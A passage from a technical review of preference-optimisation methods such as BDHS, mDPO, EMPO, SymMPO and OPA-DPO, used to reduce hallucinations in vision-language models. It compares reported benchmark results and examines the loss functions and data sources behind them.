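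### Making a model produce its own errors

These results led Amirloo and colleagues to develop bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS), which needs neither GPT-4V nor human labels. BDHS uses an answer from the instruction data as the chosen answer, then has the model rewrite parts of it while most of the image is hidden, so the model has to rely on its language prior.

The program cuts each sentence of the chosen answer at a random point. The model receives the original text up to the cut and completes the sentence with about 99% of the image vectors masked at random. In the street example, the model might receive "Two grey cars stand on" and add "a busy street with people walking by." The program restores the original text before repeating this for the next sentence, so the rejected answer keeps the structure of the chosen one. If an answer begins with "yes" or "no", the program swaps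 the word half the time. A separate model then measures how similar the two answers are in meaning. If they are nearly identical, the program tries again with a new mask and new cuts.

Masking worked better than adding noise to the image. With a noisy image, the model tended to write about the blur, a mistake it would not make with an ordinary photograph. POVID's word-by-word substitutions could also produce nonsense by changing only part of a phrase.

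Amirloo and colleagues used BDHS to produce new rejected answers for the 5,000 POVID examples. Scores rose to 88.8 on POPE and 86.3 on LLaVA-Bench, and coverage rose to 75.6%, all higher than with GPT-4V's planted errors. But the MMHal-Bench score was 2.71, about the same as before training. Generating new errors during training raised it to 2.99. BDHS can therefore replace GPT-4V as a source of errors, but preparing the errors in advance, which takes less computation, improved only object recognition and coverage and did not reduce hallucinations in open answers.

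*RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gets the errors from a similar picture. A strong model writes a good answer and then blanks out words about objects, attributes or relationships. The program finds the training image most like the original and has a model fill in the blanks based on that image. If the search for the street photograph finds another street with a pedestrian at the lights, the completed description may include the pedestrian, which is a realistic error for the original. If the result is too close to the good answer, the program tries the next most similar image.

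The improvements were small. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points on the three versions of POPE, and from 46.3% to 47.6% on HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images. The method also adds a second loss term that compares images, so the new pairs may not account for all the gain.

BDHS and Re-Align both check whether the new text differs from the original, but not whether it is false. If the new text correctly mentions traffic lights that the original left out, they still mark it as rejected, and the model learns to avoid a true statement.

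### Labels from object detectors and reference answers

An object detector can check statements about objects without relying on a language model's expectations. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) uses a detector to label preferences in a method called CHAIR-DPO. The model writes two answers about an image, and the detector lists the objects it finds there. The chosen answer is the one with the smaller share of mentioned objects missing from that list. Compagnoni and colleagues discarded the nearly 90% of pairs that tied, which left about 70,000 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

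With DPO's β at 0.2, the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object fell from 47.4% to 8.6%. On AMBER, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 35.0% to 14.7%, but coverage also fell, from 51.7% to 46.6%. Raising β to 0.5 preserved more coverage (48.7%), but more answers contained a hallucination (18.4%).

The detector's limits may explain part of this loss. If it misses the traffic lights in the street photograph, a correct answer that mentions them is penalised, so training can teach the model to leave out objects that are hard to detect. The labels also cover only the object classes in COCO, which include cars, people and traffic lights but not shops. Invented shops would go unnoticed, and so would red cars in place of grey ones. Object HalBench also uses COCO images and object labels, so a good score on it partly reflects training on the same kind of labels.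 AMBER is a better test because it has its own images and annotations.

Reference answers make it possible to check for more than hallucination. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, argue that labels based only on hallucination limit what a model can gain. Their verifier compares each answer with the known answer. To pass, an answer must imply the known answer, include its important details, avoid contradicting it and follow the instruction. Each preference pair combines an answer that passes with one that fails. Wang and colleagues collected 89,000 such pairs and report that Qwen2-VL-7B improved on tests of hallucination, general visual questions and text in images. The method depends on existing datasets with answers, so it cannot label questions without a known answer.

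### A rubric for each question

Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, have strong models write a separate checklist, or rubric, for every image and question. Each criterion comes with a reference answer, a weight from 1 to 3 and a label of essential or additional. For the question "How many cars are on the street, and what colour are they?", the rubric might contain:

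- two cars (essential, weight 3);
- grey (essential, weight 3);
- at the left kerb (additional, weight 1).

A smaller open model then scores each answer, giving no, half or full credit for each criterion. It does this three times, and the program takes the median. "Two grey cars at the left kerb" earns 7 points, while "three red cars at the left kerb" earns 1. The chosen answer in a pair must meet nearly all the essential criteria, and the rejected one must clearly fail at least one or partly fail several.

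In their larger experiment, Yu and colleagues also required the two answers in a pair to differ by at least 5 points. A single criterion is worth at most 3, so an answer with one mistake could never be paired with an otherwise identical correct answer. RLHF-V did nearly the opposite, using corrections to make the two answers as similar as possible. Among the pairs that met the threshold, those with the largest differences gave a score of 61.0 on a private benchmark, compared with 60.8 for random pairs and 60.0 for those with the smallest differences.

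The rubrics made the open judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, more accurate overall. On five tests of agreement with known preferences, it averaged 71.7% without a rubric and 74.8% with one, close to GPT-5.4's 74.9%. On one of the five, however, the rubrics lowered its accuracy from 70.7% to 69.1%. Having it reason step by step instead of using a rubric lowered its average to 69.2%.

Yu and colleagues then trained the same model on its own answers to questions about diagrams, charts and scientific reasoning. Labels based only on the outcome lowered its average score from 81.1 to 75.8, while rubric labels raised it to 82.7. With outcome labels, a correct answer could be chosen as the preferred one even if its reasoning was faulty. The private benchmark provides similar but weaker evidence, as the average rose from 59.5 to 61.0, mostly because of better perception. Neither experiment counted hallucinations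 directly, so it is still unclear whether the rubrics reduce invented details in open descriptions.

### Does a labeller pass on its own blind spots?

The main objection to AI labels is that a labeller cannot reject a mistake it would make itself. GPT-4V, which supplied the ratings for VLFeedback, hallucinated in almost half of its answers on MHumanEval. When the RLAIF-V team built the RefoMB benchmark, they chose the text-only GPT-4 as the judge and gave it long image descriptions that people had corrected. They rejected GPT-4V because it often misjudged which objects were present and how many there were.

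A labeller's errors do not set a lower limit on the trained model's errors, so the objection fails in its simplest form. After OmniLMM was trained on its own labels, people found hallucinations in a much smaller share of its answers. LLaVA-1.5 also ended up with fewer hallucinations than the larger model that labelled its data, with 44.5% on MHumanEval against 53.4%.

The likely explanation is that checking a claim is easier than writing an accurate description, because asking about the pedestrian separately removes the influence of the preceding text. Similarly, Khayatan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 correctly denied the presence of many absent objects when asked directly but accepted false premises about them. Claim-by-claim labels can train a model to use visual information it already has but often ignores while writing.

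This also fits the failure of self-labelling when the model judges whole answers. Amirloo and colleagues had LLaVA 1.6-7B choose between its own answers during training. The model seemed a reasonable judge, picking the better answer in 79% of VLFeedback pairs and 82% of RLHF-V pairs, but training on its own choices did not improve its score on their version of MMHal-Bench (2.75 before and 2.72 after). When the 34-billion-parameter version judged the answers instead, the score rose to 2.94.

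Self-labelling cannot supply information that the model cannot extract from the image. A model that misreads a sign when it writes an answer will probably misread it again when it checks that answer. There is some evidence of this limit in results on RefoMB, which measures how often a model's answer is judged more trustworthy than GPT-4V's. After OmniLMM was trained on its own labels, its rate rose from about 45% to 56% over all 360 questions but stayed at about 32% on the 39 questions about reading text. That is a small sample, but one would expect a labeller's errors in reading the image to matter on such questions.

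Using several labellers can help if they make different mistakes. Yu and colleagues had more than one model draft each rubric and then merged the drafts, partly to avoid repeating a single model's perception errors. Where a dataset had reliable human answers, they based the rubric on those. Models with similar encoders and training data may still misread the same signs, and their agreement would then make the wrong label look more certain.

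An AI labeller cannot check the image to settle matters of taste, such as whether people want a long or a short description. It can only guess these preferences from its training. The 76% agreement between GPT-4V and human annotators came from a single written guide and a handful of volunteers, so it is weak evidence of what other users would prefer.

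## Does the model learn to use the image, or only to prefer certain wording?

A preference pair can teach a model to check the image, or only to favour a certain style of answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, tested which happens by removing the images from the training data. They trained Bunny, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs from the Silkie dataset, once with the images and once without. On MMHal-Bench, where every question comes with an image, the version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

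### Why the loss allows it

The DPO loss depends on how far training widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split this gap into two parts:

gap = text part + image part

The text part is the gap between the chosen and rejected answers that remains when the model receives only the question. The image part is the amount the image adds to that gap.

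In the street example, the two descriptions had log-probabilities of −40 and −42, a gap of 2. Suppose that without the picture the description with the pedestrian is slightly more likely, so the text part of the gap is −1 and the image part is 3. Training that widens the gap to 8 lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.437. The model can reach this same loss either by raising the image part to 9 or by raising the text part to 5, with the other part unchanged. In the second case, it has only learned to avoid sentences about pedestrians.

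The Silkie data may make it easy for a model to learn only to prefer certain wording, because GPT-4V rated the answers and gave its own the highest scores on average. The model may therefore be able to predict some of the preferences from style alone.

The no-image test covers only one small model, one dataset and 96 questions. It shows that the images added nothing measurable to the training, but not that the model trained with images ignores them when it answers. A model can also hallucinate less after learning only to prefer certain wording. For example, a model that rarely mentions pedestrians will make fewer mistakes about empty streets, but it will also miss some pedestrians who are there.

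Models may neglect the picture even before preference training. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, measured how well an open model predicted a caption when given the matching picture, a contradictory picture or no picture. On average over 1,000 examples, the model predicted the caption best with no picture and worst with the matching one. Short captions may be a poor guide to how a model writes its own answers, but a model that used the picture well should predict the caption at least as well with the matching picture as with a contradictory one.

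### The same answer with a worse image

Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds a second kind of pair. The question and the chosen answer stay fixed, and only the image changes:

image loss = − log sigmoid(β · [log(π(chosen | original) / π_ref(chosen | original)) − log(π(chosen | worse) / π_ref(chosen | worse))])

Suppose the reference model gives the accurate street description a log-probability of −40 with the original photograph and −43 with a damaged copy. The table shows three possible results of training with β = 0.1.

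| | Original image | Worse image | Margin | Image loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −43 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Answer more likely with either image | −37 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Answer more likely with the original, less with the copy | −38 | −49 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| Answer less likely with the copy only | −40 | −51 | 0.8 | 0.371 |

A general preference for the answer's wording no longer helps, since it raises the answer's probability equally with the original image and the damaged one. But the last row shows that the model can lower the loss just by responding to the damage, without getting better at describing the original.

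A third term, the anchor, addresses the falling probability of chosen answers under DPO:

anchor loss = − log sigmoid(β · log(π(chosen | original) / π_ref(chosen | original)) − δ)

Wang and colleagues set δ to 0. If the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 2, the anchor loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598, and if the log-probability drops by 3, the loss rises to 0.854. The anchor only penalises a negative reward, although the paper describes it as forcing the chosen answer's reward to be positive. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the DPO, image and anchor losses.

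It is unclear how much of the original image remains in the worse one. Wang and colleagues describe "randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image", which could mean that they kept less than 20% or removed less than 20%. Their remark that the result contains too little visual information fits the first interpretation, but their description of images with parts erased fits the second.

### What mDPO gained

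Wang and colleagues trained two models on the same 10,000 pairs. The figures are shares of answers or descriptions with a hallucination.

| Model | Training | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny | None | 58% | 43.0% |
| Bunny | DPO | 56% | 44.3% |
| Bunny | mDPO | 42% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 57% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 65% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 54% | 35.7% |

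Plain DPO made LLaVA-1.5 worse on MMHal-Bench, though the model invented objects in fewer of its descriptions. mDPO did better than DPO throughout, but on MMHal-Bench it beat LLaVA-1.5 without preference training by only about three answers. Bunny improved more with mDPO, but it also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images.

The image pairs mattered more than the anchor. Bunny's hallucination rates were 53% on MMHal-Bench and 40.3% on Object HalBench without the image pairs, compared with 48% and 34.3% without the anchor. When an unrelated picture replaced the crop as the worse image, 40.7% of Bunny's descriptions contained an invented object, about the same as with no image pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that an unrelated picture is too easy to tell from the original.

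Experts also compared Bunny's answers on MMHal-Bench after training with mDPO and with DPO. They judged the mDPO answer better or equally good in 89% of cases and the DPO answer better in 11%.

About half of mDPO's advantage in the MMHal-Bench score came from 12 questions with false premises. Bunny averaged 0.83 out of 6 on these questions before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Its score on questions about attributes, such as an object's colour, fell from 3.92 to 3.25 with DPO and 3.08 with mDPO. Twelve questions per category is very few, but the pattern suggests that the model got better at rejecting false premises without getting better at seeing details.

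### Editing the objects in the picture

A crop may remove something the answer never mentions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces EMPO, a method that edits the relevant objects instead. GPT-4o-mini lists the objects in the question and answer, a detector finds them in the picture, and an image generator deletes 30% of them or replaces them with plausible alternatives. In the street photograph, the generator might paint over the cars or turn them into vans.

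EMPO then makes three comparisons. The first follows mDPO, with the edited picture as the worse image. The second keeps the picture and answer but changes the question, for example by asking about vans. The third is ordinary DPO, which compares two answers. EMPO also gives more weight to the words that name the edited objects.

When the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 on the RLAIF-V pairs, 19.1% of its descriptions on Object HalBench contained an invented object after DPO and 7.2% after EMPO. The rate was 10.8% after EMPO without the image comparison, so EMPO's other additions account for much of the improvement. The image comparison mattered more on MMHal-Bench, where the hallucination rate was 36.6% after DPO, 34.4% after EMPO without the image comparison and 25.6% after full EMPO.

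EMPO did not improve perception in general. On the perception half of MME, the model's score fell from 1,497 before training to 1,357 after DPO and 1,390 after EMPO.

### Two images, each with its own answer

mDPO always treats the same image as the better one. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object to this on mathematical grounds. In the derivation of DPO, the normalising term Z cancels because both answers belong to the same image and question. When the image changes, Z changes too, so the two terms in mDPO's image loss do not cancel. The loss may still work in practice, but it does not follow from the Bradley–Terry model as DPO does.

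Their own method, SymMPO, pairs each picture with the most similar real picture in the dataset and obtains a good answer for each. It then compares the two answers twice:

loss = − log sigmoid(margin of answer 1 over answer 2, given image 1) − log sigmoid(margin of answer 2 over answer 1, given image 2)

Suppose the second picture shows a similar street with one red car. A model that has learned only to prefer the wording "two grey cars" might give that answer a margin of 0.6 with both pictures. Its loss would be 0.437 for the first picture and 1.037 for the second, a total of 1.474, which is higher than the initial 1.386. Neither a preference for certain wording nor a general bias against one of the pictures can lower this loss. The model has to match answers to images, although it may do so using obvious differences between the scenes.

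SymMPO also includes ordinary DPO, an anchor for both answers and a small penalty when the two margins differ. Liu and colleagues compared it with DPO and mDPO on the same 21,400 image-question pairs, using LLaVA-1.5-7B. Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions was 71.8% before training, 71.3% with DPO, 80.6% with mDPO and 82.6% with SymMPO.

The symmetric comparison explains little of that gain. Accuracy was still 81.7% without it, but fell to 79.5% without the anchor. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 42.7% to 50.0% without the symmetric comparison and to 59.4% without the anchor. The anchor, which keeps good answers probable, may therefore have helped at least as much as comparing images.

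Wu, Sun and colleagues had proposed a symmetric method, S-VCO, a few months earlier. It raises an answer's probability above the no-image level when the image matches the answer, and lowers it below that level when the image contradicts the answer. Then it swaps the roles of the two images. Their dataset has about 11,000 image pairs that differ in an object, an attribute, a number or a position. Most of the differences were made by image editing, which leaves traces that a one-sided loss could teach the model to recognise. Swapping the roles makes those traces useless, because the edited image is the matching one half the time.

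*Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) combines these ideas in an objective called JoMPO. For each answer, the model must rank the matching image first, no image second and the mismatched image last. The loss uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. JoMPO also applies ordinary DPO to both images, so it compares answers as well as images. The 5,000 image pairs are ones that the CLIP encoder represents almost identically but DINOv2, a purely visual encoder, can distinguish, such as a butterfly facing left and one facing right.

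The next table compares three of these methods with plain DPO on the same data. All figures are for LLaVA-1.5-7B and give the share of outputs that contain a hallucination.

| Method | Test | Before | Plain DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPO | Object HalBench | 52.3% | 19.1% | 7.2% |
| EMPO | MMHal-Bench | 52.7% | 36.6% | 25.6% |
| SymMPO | Object HalBench | 56.5% | 12.9% | 19.5% |
| SymMPO | MMHal-Bench | 56.2% | 49.0% | 42.7% |
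| JoMPO | Object HalBench | 55.7% | 28.3% | 12.3% |
| JoMPO | MMHal-Bench | 61% | 52% | 43% |

Plain DPO gave very different results depending on the data. It left 49.0% of descriptions with an invented object in Wang and colleagues' experiment but only 12.9% in Liu and colleagues'. mDPO (19.9%) and SymMPO both had higher rates than DPO on Liu and colleagues' pairs. Liu and colleagues blame the captions behind their training pairs for missing fine details, but DPO learned from the same captions. Their result shows that DPO can greatly reduce invented objects without any image comparison, while leaving yes/no accuracy unchanged.

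### Images that invite a hallucination

*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for pictures that make the language prior most misleading. A detector finds an object and the program masks it, and these two steps repeat until the detector no longer finds the object. The model then describes the masked picture ten times. If at least five descriptions mention the missing object, the picture goes into the training set. Typical cases are a bathroom without its sink or a railway without its train.

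Unlike mDPO, HII-DPO compares two answers to the altered picture. The model writes descriptions sentence by sentence, and the detector checks the objects they mention. Both answers in a pair start with the same text, then one continues with a sentence the altered picture supports and the other with a sentence that mentions an invented object. Training therefore penalises only the false sentence.

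About 800 such pictures, chosen because they misled every model the researchers tried, also serve as a benchmark. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5 reported the masked object when asked about it directly or when describing the picture.

| Training | 7B, asked | 7B, describing | 13B, asked | 13B, describing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 68.6% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| mDPO | 50.7% | 53.2% | 45.6% | 48.3% |
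| HII-DPO | 28.1% | 18.8% | 43.8% | 17.5% |

mDPO hardly changed the smaller model's answers to direct questions. For the larger model it helped, but plain DPO in another team's version did about as well (46.2%). Yang and colleagues nevertheless call image-contrast methods particularly effective on direct questions.

The right answer in this benchmark is always that the object is absent, so a model could improve by saying "no" more often. HII-DPO also trains on the same kind of masks, so the model might learn that a masked patch means something is missing. Results on ordinary photographs suggest that it learned more than these shortcuts. On Object HalBench, the share of the smaller model's descriptions with an invented object fell from 52.7% to 4.0%. SENTINEL, which uses similar sentence-level pairs without masked images, reached 5.5%, so the masks added only a little on that benchmark.

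Yang and colleagues also trained on SENTINEL's data with an added mDPO-style loss, using their masked pictures as the worse images. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell further, to 1.5%, but accuracy dropped on all four general tests, including from 78.4% to 77.0% on VQAv2. Their explanation, which also applies to mDPO, is that the loss makes the whole description less probable even when most of it is still true of the masked image, as when the masked street photograph lacks only its cars. The model may therefore learn that detailed answers are risky.

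### Better sight or detection of damage?

Feng and colleagues call the underlying problem visual insensitivity. They plotted LLaVA's internal vectors for 200 pictures, both intact and with important parts removed, and the two groups largely overlapped both before and after DPO. Their method, PEA-DPO, covers a random 9% of a picture, repeats this 30 times and keeps the version that CLIP rates least similar to the original. Like mDPO, it then compares the chosen answer on the original image with the same answer on the covered one, and the chosen answer with the rejected one on the original. The tested version drops the reference model and stops training on a pair once the gap reaches a target.

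LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate fell from 53.6% to 4.3% on Object HalBench and from 54% to 36% on MMHal-Bench, with some loss of coverage. Feng and colleagues' equations do not establish their claim that their loss provably reduces visual insensitivity. A model could learn to lower the log-probability of every description by 8 when part of the picture is covered. This would count as a success in the image comparison, because the chosen answer would depend more on the image. But the rejected answer's log-probability would also fall by 8, so the picture would help the model choose between the two answers no more than before. Their formula includes the rejected answer's change, but they treat it as secondary. The model can also widen the gap between two answers on the original picture through the text part alone.

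The comparison of worse images supports the same conclusion. A rotated photograph still shows nearly everything in the original, so an accurate description remains mostly true. Yet using rotated photographs as the worse images cut the hallucination rate on AMBER from 36.4% to 12.5%, close to the 10.3% reached with carefully chosen masks. Most of that reduction therefore cannot depend on removing evidence from the picture. The masks had a clearer advantage on MMHal-Bench, where the hallucination rate was 36% with masks and 46% with rotation.

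Kim and Yoon ran a similar comparison without JoMPO's ranking. Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions was 81.7% with their matched pictures, 81.4% with crops, 81.2% with black images and 80.9% with random ones. Plain DPO on the same data, with no image comparison, also reached 81.4%.

Tests of perception are a more direct check, because a model cannot do well on them by being wary of damaged pictures. Wu, Sun and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with mDPO on about 10,000 VLFeedback pairs. Its score fell from 59.3 to 53.2 on CVBench, a test of visual perception, from 56.0 to 50.3 on MMVP, which uses similar-looking pictures that CLIP confuses, and from 46.4 to 41.7 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. But its score rose from 35.3 to 44.2 on RealWorldQA, another visual test, and a newer LLaVA model's scores on the first three tests barely changed.

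Pairs with real differences between the pictures did better. S-VCO raised LLaVA-1.5's CVBench score to 63.5, but plain DPO on the same dataset reached 63.2, so the data seems to have mattered more than the loss. S-VCO had a clearer lead on the newer model, which scored 67.6 before training, 68.8 with DPO and 71.0 with S-VCO. Training it to imitate the correct answers to both pictures lowered the score to 66.6, which suggests the comparison itself was useful.

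JoMPO also improved LLaVA-1.5, from 61.6 to 63.0 on CVBench and from 59.3 to 62.3 on MMVP. The gains are small, and Kim and Yoon selected their training images using the same idea that underlies MMVP. They also did supervised fine-tuning first, which may account for part of the improvement.

*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* argues that models often attend to the right part of an image but don't rely on what it shows. In its examples, attention falls on the correct region even when the answer is wrong. Enlarging the regions with the most attention raised a Qwen model's accuracy on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, from 77.3% to 84.1%. But enlargement also gives the encoder more detail, so the model may have been unable to read the text before. The method trains the model to give a correct answer the highest probability with the enlarged image, a lower probability with the original, and the lowest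 with a noisy copy.

The same paper retested DPO and mDPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much stronger model than LLaVA-1.5. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate was 27.5% before training, 27.0% with DPO and 27.2% with mDPO, so the image pairs brought no visible benefit. On KIE-HVQA, which measures how well models read text in images, accuracy fell from 43.5% to 29.0% after DPO and 27.8% after mDPO. The paper's own method also lowered it, to 31.6%, a drop the researchers attribute partly to the test's long and complicated instructions.

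## Does it matter whether the model wrote the answers it learns from?

Plain DPO removed most of a model's invented objects in some experiments and few of them in others. One possible reason is who wrote the answers in the preference pairs. Researchers call data on-policy when the model being trained wrote the answers or would be likely to write them, and off-policy when it would be unlikely to. Reinforcement learning uses a stricter definition: only answers from the current version of the model count as on-policy, so every update makes existing answers slightly off-policy.

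### How training answers can miss the model's own errors

Suppose a model writes "Two grey cars stand on an empty street while a pedestrian waits at the traffic lights," but the pedestrian is invented. An expert might replace this with "A pair of saloons sits at the kerb of a deserted shopping parade." The new description is accurate, but the model would almost never write it, so the two descriptions differ in wording as well as content. Deliberately adding errors to a good description creates another problem, because they may not be errors the model makes. If GPT-4V adds a tram, the model learns not to invent trams, which it may never have done, and may still invent pedestrians.

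In *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) measured how much an expert's wording differs from a model's own. They took 200 descriptions in which LLaVA-1.5-7B had hallucinated and obtained two corrected versions of each, one from GPT-4V and one from LLaVA itself, given a list of its errors. LLaVA assigned GPT-4V's corrections a much lower probability per token than its original answers, and its own corrections about the same probability as the originals. Both models also added details, so the gap may reflect the details GPT-4V added as well as how it writes.

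### Can DPO learn an answer the model would never write?

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* argues that DPO cannot teach a model answers that the model would almost never write itself, and presents a method called OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO) to get round the problem. The argument starts from the KL penalty that DPO inherits from RLHF, which averages log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) over the policy's answers.

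If the reference model gives an expert's correction a probability close to zero, the policy incurs a very large penalty for making that correction at all likely, and this penalty approaches infinity as the reference probability approaches zero. The paper concludes that a policy trained on this objective can never learn such an answer.

The paper claims that a single update raises the implicit reward of an improbable answer so much that the pair's weight in training falls from 0.5 towards zero, even though the answer is still far too improbable for the model to write.

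"Never" is true only in the limit, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so the penalty is always finite. Suppose the reference model gives its own flawed description a log-probability of −40 and the expert's correction −90. With β at 0.1, each point of reward advantage raises the correction's log-probability relative to the flawed description's by 10 under the optimal policy, so the correction needs a 5-point advantage to become equally likely. In the Bradley–Terry model, that means people would prefer the correction 99.3% of the time, which is demanding but possible.

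Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument with a limit on the reward in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy can multiply an answer's probability by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An answer with a one-in-a-billion chance would rise to at most about one in 45,000.

The weight on the pair also shrinks more gradually than the OPA-DPO argument implies. If training raises the correction's log-probability from −90 to −84 and leaves the other answer alone, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.35, the same fall as for an answer that started at −40 and rose by the same amount. The weight reaches 0.007 only when the correction is as probable as the other answer. The loss can still improve a good deal while the correction stays improbable, and that part of the argument is sound.

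That may not matter much, because the probability of one exact wording is a poor guide to what a model has learned. Even the model's own description, with a log-probability of −40, has a probability of about four in a billion billion. The model can benefit from the expert's sentence without reproducing it, as long as it becomes less likely to add the pedestrian.

Yu and colleagues also argue that off-policy training leaves the wrong token the model is most likely to produce ahead of any correct token that was not in the pair. With planted errors, training pushes down a token that the model would hardly ever produce. This frees very little probability, and most of it goes to tokens that were already likely, including the model's own mistake. The argument is weaker for corrected answers, because raising a correct token takes probability mostly from the most likely token, which in this case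 is the wrong one.

### OPA-DPO with and without its fine-tuning step

OPA-DPO brings the expert's corrections within the model's reach before DPO begins. It has four steps:

1. The model answers 4,800 questions about images from the RLAIF-V dataset.
2. GPT-4V, given the image and a reference answer, corrects each sentence with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the corrected answers and the reference answers.
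4. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model, which also becomes the new reference model.

The last step adds an image comparison like mDPO's, an anchor for the chosen answers, and sentence weights based on GPT-4V's severity scores. The stated aim of the weights is to focus on errors, but the published weights are highest for sentences that needed no correction. Removing the weights changed the results only slightly.

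The table separates the two training steps for both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The hallucination figures are shares of answers or descriptions.

| Model | Training | Hallucination, AMBER | Coverage, AMBER | Hallucination, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| 7B | Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| 7B | DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| 7B | Both | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |
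| 13B | None | 31.8% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| 13B | Fine-tuning only | 21.4% | 54.1% | 31.3% |
| 13B | DPO only | 27.5% | 50.4% | 32.7% |
| 13B | Both | 12.8% | 48.3% | 16.3% |

DPO without the fine-tuning step still removed a third of the smaller model's hallucinations on AMBER and more than half on Object HalBench. The model had clearly learned something from these answers, despite the claim that it could not.

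The two steps together did much better, but fine-tuning alone also helped, so the total improvement does not show that fine-tuning made DPO more effective. A fairer test is the share of existing hallucinations that DPO removes. On AMBER, DPO removed 50% after fine-tuning and 35% without it for the smaller model, and 40% against 14% for the larger one. On Object HalBench, it removed a larger share after fine-tuning for the larger model (48% against 36%) but a slightly smaller share for the smaller one (54% against 59%). Three of the four comparisons therefore support the on-policy explanation. Fine-tuning on different accurate answers before the same DPO step would test whether the match between the two sets of answers matters.

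The paper also measured how much each training stage changed the smaller model's token probabilities. The average KL divergence was 0.276 for fine-tuning, 0.039 for DPO without fine-tuning and 0.025 for DPO after fine-tuning. After DPO alone, GPT-4V's corrections were hardly more probable than before, which the paper treats as evidence that DPO failed to teach the model these corrections. But DPO after fine-tuning changed the probabilities even less and still halved the model's hallucination rate on AMBER, so a small change in probabilities can change behaviour substantially.

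### Ready-made pairs against the model's own answers

Amirloo and colleagues compared offline and online training on the same base model, LLaVA 1.6-7B. Offline DPO used the ready-made answer pairs in POVID or RLHF-V. Online DPO used only the images and questions from these datasets. The model wrote new answers during training, and LLaVA 1.6-34B chose between them. A mixed version used a ready-made pair half the time and a new one the other half.

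| Dataset | Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | Offline | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 73.5% |
| POVID | Online | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 68.5% |
| POVID | Mixed | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 74.5% |
| RLHF-V | Offline | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 64.3% |
| RLHF-V | Online | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 68.1% |
| RLHF-V | Mixed | 85.6 | 3.16 | 78.5 | 67.8% |

With POVID, the better source depended on what was measured. The planted errors, though written by GPT-4V, taught the model more about which objects were present, while the model's own answers improved general quality more. Mixing the two kept most of both advantages. Online training barely changed the POPE score, which was 86.4 before training.

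With RLHF-V, online training did better than offline training on seven of the eight measures that Amirloo and colleagues report. Much of this advantage came from avoiding the damage done by offline training, which lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by about ten points. Small differences on that test mean little, because the study reports a score of 80.9 for the untrained model in one table and 79.0 in another.

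The online and offline data differed in more than who wrote the answers, because a larger LLaVA model judged the online answers, while GPT-4V and human annotators had produced the offline pairs. The choice of questions also mattered. With the same writer and judge, online training scored 3.27 on MMHal-Bench with RLHF-V's questions and 2.94 with POVID's.

### Repeated rounds and self-scored answers

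Collecting new answers between rounds of DPO, as RLAIF-V does, takes fewer resources and still keeps the data current. Yu and colleagues do the same but require the chosen answer to be free of hallucinations, not just better than the other. They train a classifier to estimate how likely a response is to contain a hallucination, given the image, the question and the known answer. For each question, the response with the lowest estimate becomes the chosen answer and the one with the highest becomes the rejected answer. They report that this cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by a relative 50.8%.

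The method drops any question for which all the responses pass or all fail, so training never includes an error that the model makes every time. This is a basic limit of learning only from the model's own answers. An expert's correction can supply a correct answer that the model never produces.

Lim and colleagues try to combine the two. Object detectors and two Qwen3-VL models find the errors in LLaVA's description, and LLaVA rewrites it, adding details that pass the same checks. After training on 5,200 pairs, the share of the smaller model's AMBER answers that contained a hallucination fell from 32.5% to 12.6%. Coverage also fell, from 50.5% to 40.8%, despite the added details in the chosen answers. The larger model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 54% to 58%.

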